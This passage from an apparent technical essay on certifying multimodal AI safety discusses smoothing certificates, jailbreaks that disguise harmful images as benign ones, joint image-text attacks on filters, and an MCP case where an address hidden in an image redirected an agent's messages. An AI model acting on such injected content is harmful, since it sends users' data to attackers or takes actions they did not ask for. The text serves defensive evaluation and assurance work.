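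They tested smoothing on LLaVA-1.6 with harmful requests from Qi and colleagues, using noise of 0.5 and the language model Gemma 2 as the judge. Certification took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre processors with 100 noisy copies, and 38 seconds with 1,000. Using 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 would. For one of the requests they show in detail, certification failed because the model mostly gave harmful answers to the noisy images, and smoothing can only stabilise a refusal the model already tends to give.

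Seferis and colleagues prove that their certificate stays valid for any judge that errs less than half the time, but the proof assumes the judge is equally likely to misjudge a harmful answer and a harmless one. Suppose half of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge mistakes 40% of those for harmless but never mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one. It then counts 70% of the answers as harmless, and the formula gives a radius of 0.26 when the correct radius is zero. A developer would have to measure the two kinds of error separately.

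Each new text request also needs its own certificate of this kind, because the researchers add noise only to the image. They leave changes to the text for future work. The second claim, however, has to hold for any text the user types.

### Safe parts and unsafe combinations

*Jailbreak in pieces* shows why the words "for every text" matter. It paired a vague, generic request with an image that looked harmless to a person but whose CLIP vector matched that of a harmful picture. The text alone contained nothing to refuse, but combined with the image it led the model to answer about the harmful subject.

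Three volunteers judged 87% of LLaVA's answers and 63% of LLaMA-Adapter V2's to be harmful when the attack used the most effective kind of target picture. When the researchers matched the image to the CLIP vector of a harmful text instead, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. They suspect the modality gap, which would put these images far from any that the language models had learned to interpret. Both models date from 2023. The main results don't include tests with the undisguised harmful pictures, so it is unclear how much the disguise raised or lowered the success rate.

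In those attacks the encoder was at fault, because it gave a harmless-looking image the vector of a harmful one. But an image and text can be unsafe together even when every part of the system works correctly. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 400 unperturbed examples from a set of hateful memes. In each example, a safety filter approved the picture alone and the text alone but flagged the pair. Separate text and image filters would approve all 400, however accurate each filter was.

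Separate certificates for the image and the text don't guarantee robustness when an attacker changes both. Consider a filter that checks noisy copies of an input and flags the input if it flags most of the copies. Suppose it flags 70% of them. The worst permitted change to the image alone reduces that share to 55%, as does the worst permitted change to the text alone. Each certificate is valid because the filter still flags the input. Making both changes might reduce the share to 40%, because both use up the same margin, and the filter would then miss the input.

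Delattre and colleagues derived a certificate that covers changes to the image and the text at once. Their method adds noise to the image, randomly replaces some text tokens, and calculates the worst joint effect. They compared it with smoothing only the image, using 100 examples where at least one method could certify something. The average certified radius for the image was 3.99 when only the image could change, and 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token to the text.

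These radii are about ten times the 0.32 of the earlier example, mainly because the filter flags an input if more than about 1 in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe, rather than requiring a majority. If half of an input's copies look unsafe, its radius would be zero under majority voting, but here it is 3.9 times the noise. The low threshold makes unsafe inputs hard to hide, but the filter will also flag a harmless input unless almost all of its noisy copies look safe.

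The protection against changes to the text is much weaker. Once the attacker could append five tokens, the method certified almost nothing, and the automated text attacks of 2023 already changed up to 30 tokens. Certifying one input took about 500 seconds on a fast processor. The certificate covers only the filter's verdict, not the answer that a language model writes.

### Damage to several inputs at once

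The results in *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) might suggest that joint attacks are a minor concern. The study damaged the text, images and sound in 273 multiple-choice questions, for example by dropping words, adding visual noise or muting part of a recording. It tested four models with 29 combinations of damage each. Accuracy was lower than under the worst damage to a single input in only 3 of these 116 tests. All three involved Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, and the largest difference was 1.09 percentage points.

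This comparison is demanding because the worst single damage is often much more severe than the damage in the combination. The detailed figures for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus show a stronger interaction. Lightly thinning out the words lowered the model's score by 1.4 points, and heavy visual noise lowered it by 3.3. Together they lowered it by 10.6, more than twice the sum. On average, though, combined damage lowered scores by less than the sum of the separate drops.

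More importantly, Kang and colleagues tested corruption rather than deliberate attacks. They chose the types of damage in advance and did not optimise them against the models, so they describe their results as a lower bound on how sensitive the models may be. An attacker searches for the rare combination that makes a model fail and can adjust the image to suit the text. Delattre and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which changing the image or the text alone often had little effect, but coordinated changes to both succeeded much more often. The corruption tests also measured how often models answered ordinary questions correctly, which may not predict whether a model refuses a harmful request or ignores an injected instruction.

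### Assuming that perception will fail

A containment argument instead has to show that the application performs only permitted actions, whatever the model outputs. This claim does not involve r or noise, and it holds even if the encoder and the backbone both fail. Engineers can check much of it by reading the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools.

Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, tested this on tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. In one case, an attacker put the address of a chat channel in an image attachment, where the model could read it. The agent, built on GPT-4.1-mini, read the address and sent its message there in all five runs. The researchers then hardened the server with measures including a list of allowed destinations and checks on sensitive values. In five more runs, the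 agent still read the image and sent a message, but never to the attacker's channel.

Zero successes in five runs of one attack is compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The design of the defence is better evidence than the count. If the server rejects every destination that isn't on the list, it doesn't matter how well an image misleads the model, and the runs only confirm that the code works. But the hardening changed several things at once, including the tool descriptions the model reads, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the list.

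Hao and Tan also compared servers before and after hardening in three larger workflows. The attack success rate fell from 33% to zero for email and from 75% to 50% for a cryptocurrency service, but rose from 8% to 25% for document handling. An automatic check of the code had found no remaining faults in any of the three. A developer therefore has to check both whether the code passes review and which actions an attacker can still cause.

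Containment can't protect the user from a false description. If a model describes a tank as an ambulance, there is no action to block, and a person may rely on the answer. Containment also can't stop a jailbreak when the harm lies in the text itself. And a permitted action may be all an attacker needs. Qian and Kang misled a shopping agent, whose job was to buy products, into buying an expensive one instead of a cheap one. A shop could have prevented this by checking the price in its own database, but many facts in a photograph have no second source.

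Lists of permitted destinations also suit some products better than others. A company can list the channels that its reporting agent may use, whereas a personal assistant has to write to people it has never contacted. The assistant can ask the user to confirm first, but the calendar theft from Gemini succeeded because a setting had turned off that confirmation.

### Claims, evidence and rechecking

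The table sets out the claims that a developer would need for a complete argument.

| Claim | Evidence a developer can get now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives the picture that the user sees | Review of the resizing code; a preview of the resized image | Protection when nobody looks at the preview |
| Permitted image changes keep the encoder's vectors within r | Attacks by testers who know the defence; certificates for very small changes | Certificates for patch vectors at realistic budgets |
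| The backbone behaves acceptably for every vector within r, with any text | Attacks on its input vectors; text jailbreaks; refusal tests with blank images | Any proof |
| Joint changes to image and text don't defeat the safety filter | Joint certificates for up to a few added tokens | Certificates for longer text and for written answers |
| A misled model can't cause a forbidden action | Code review; attacks on the complete agent | Protection against false answers and misuse of permitted actions |

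The evidence for each component also has to match the evidence for the next one where the two connect. A limit on cosine similarity does not restrict a vector's length, which also affects LLaVA's connector. Similarly, a limit on changes to the uploaded file is different from a limit on changes made after resizing.

The practical advantage of an assume-guarantee argument is that a developer can replace one part without rechecking all the others, provided that the new part satisfies the old claim. For a new encoder this condition is stricter than it sounds. The developer checked the backbone near the old encoder's vectors, so the new encoder has to satisfy

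|E_new(x + δ) − E_old(x)| ≤ r.

An encoder can be very robust and still fail this test, because its vectors for clean images differ from the original encoder's. FARE's training reduces this difference, which is why Schlarmann and colleagues could install it in LLaVA without retraining anything else. They measured the benefit but did not prove a value of r. AdvXLCLIP-L is more robust, but it needs a new connector, so a developer who adopts it has to repeat every check on the connector and the backbone.

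If the developer replaces the connector or the backbone, the encoder's r is still valid, but the claim about the backbone no longer holds. The developer has to retest text jailbreaks, refusals with blank images and tolerance of altered vectors, even if the new language model is safer than the old one on text alone.

For all of these tests, testers have to compute new attacks for each version of the system, because stored attack images can fail on a new version that is just as vulnerable. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, one extra stage of connector training stopped a jailbreak image from working, although nothing suggests that the retrained model was harder to attack with a new image.

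New preprocessing code requires a new check for hidden pictures, because two libraries can resize the same file differently. A new tool requires a review of the permitted actions, including whether text from one tool can select the target of another. Adding a modality affects the security argument most. If a developer adds speech to a model that accepts text and images, the backbone must behave acceptably with any text and any sound, and the earlier tests did not cover sound.
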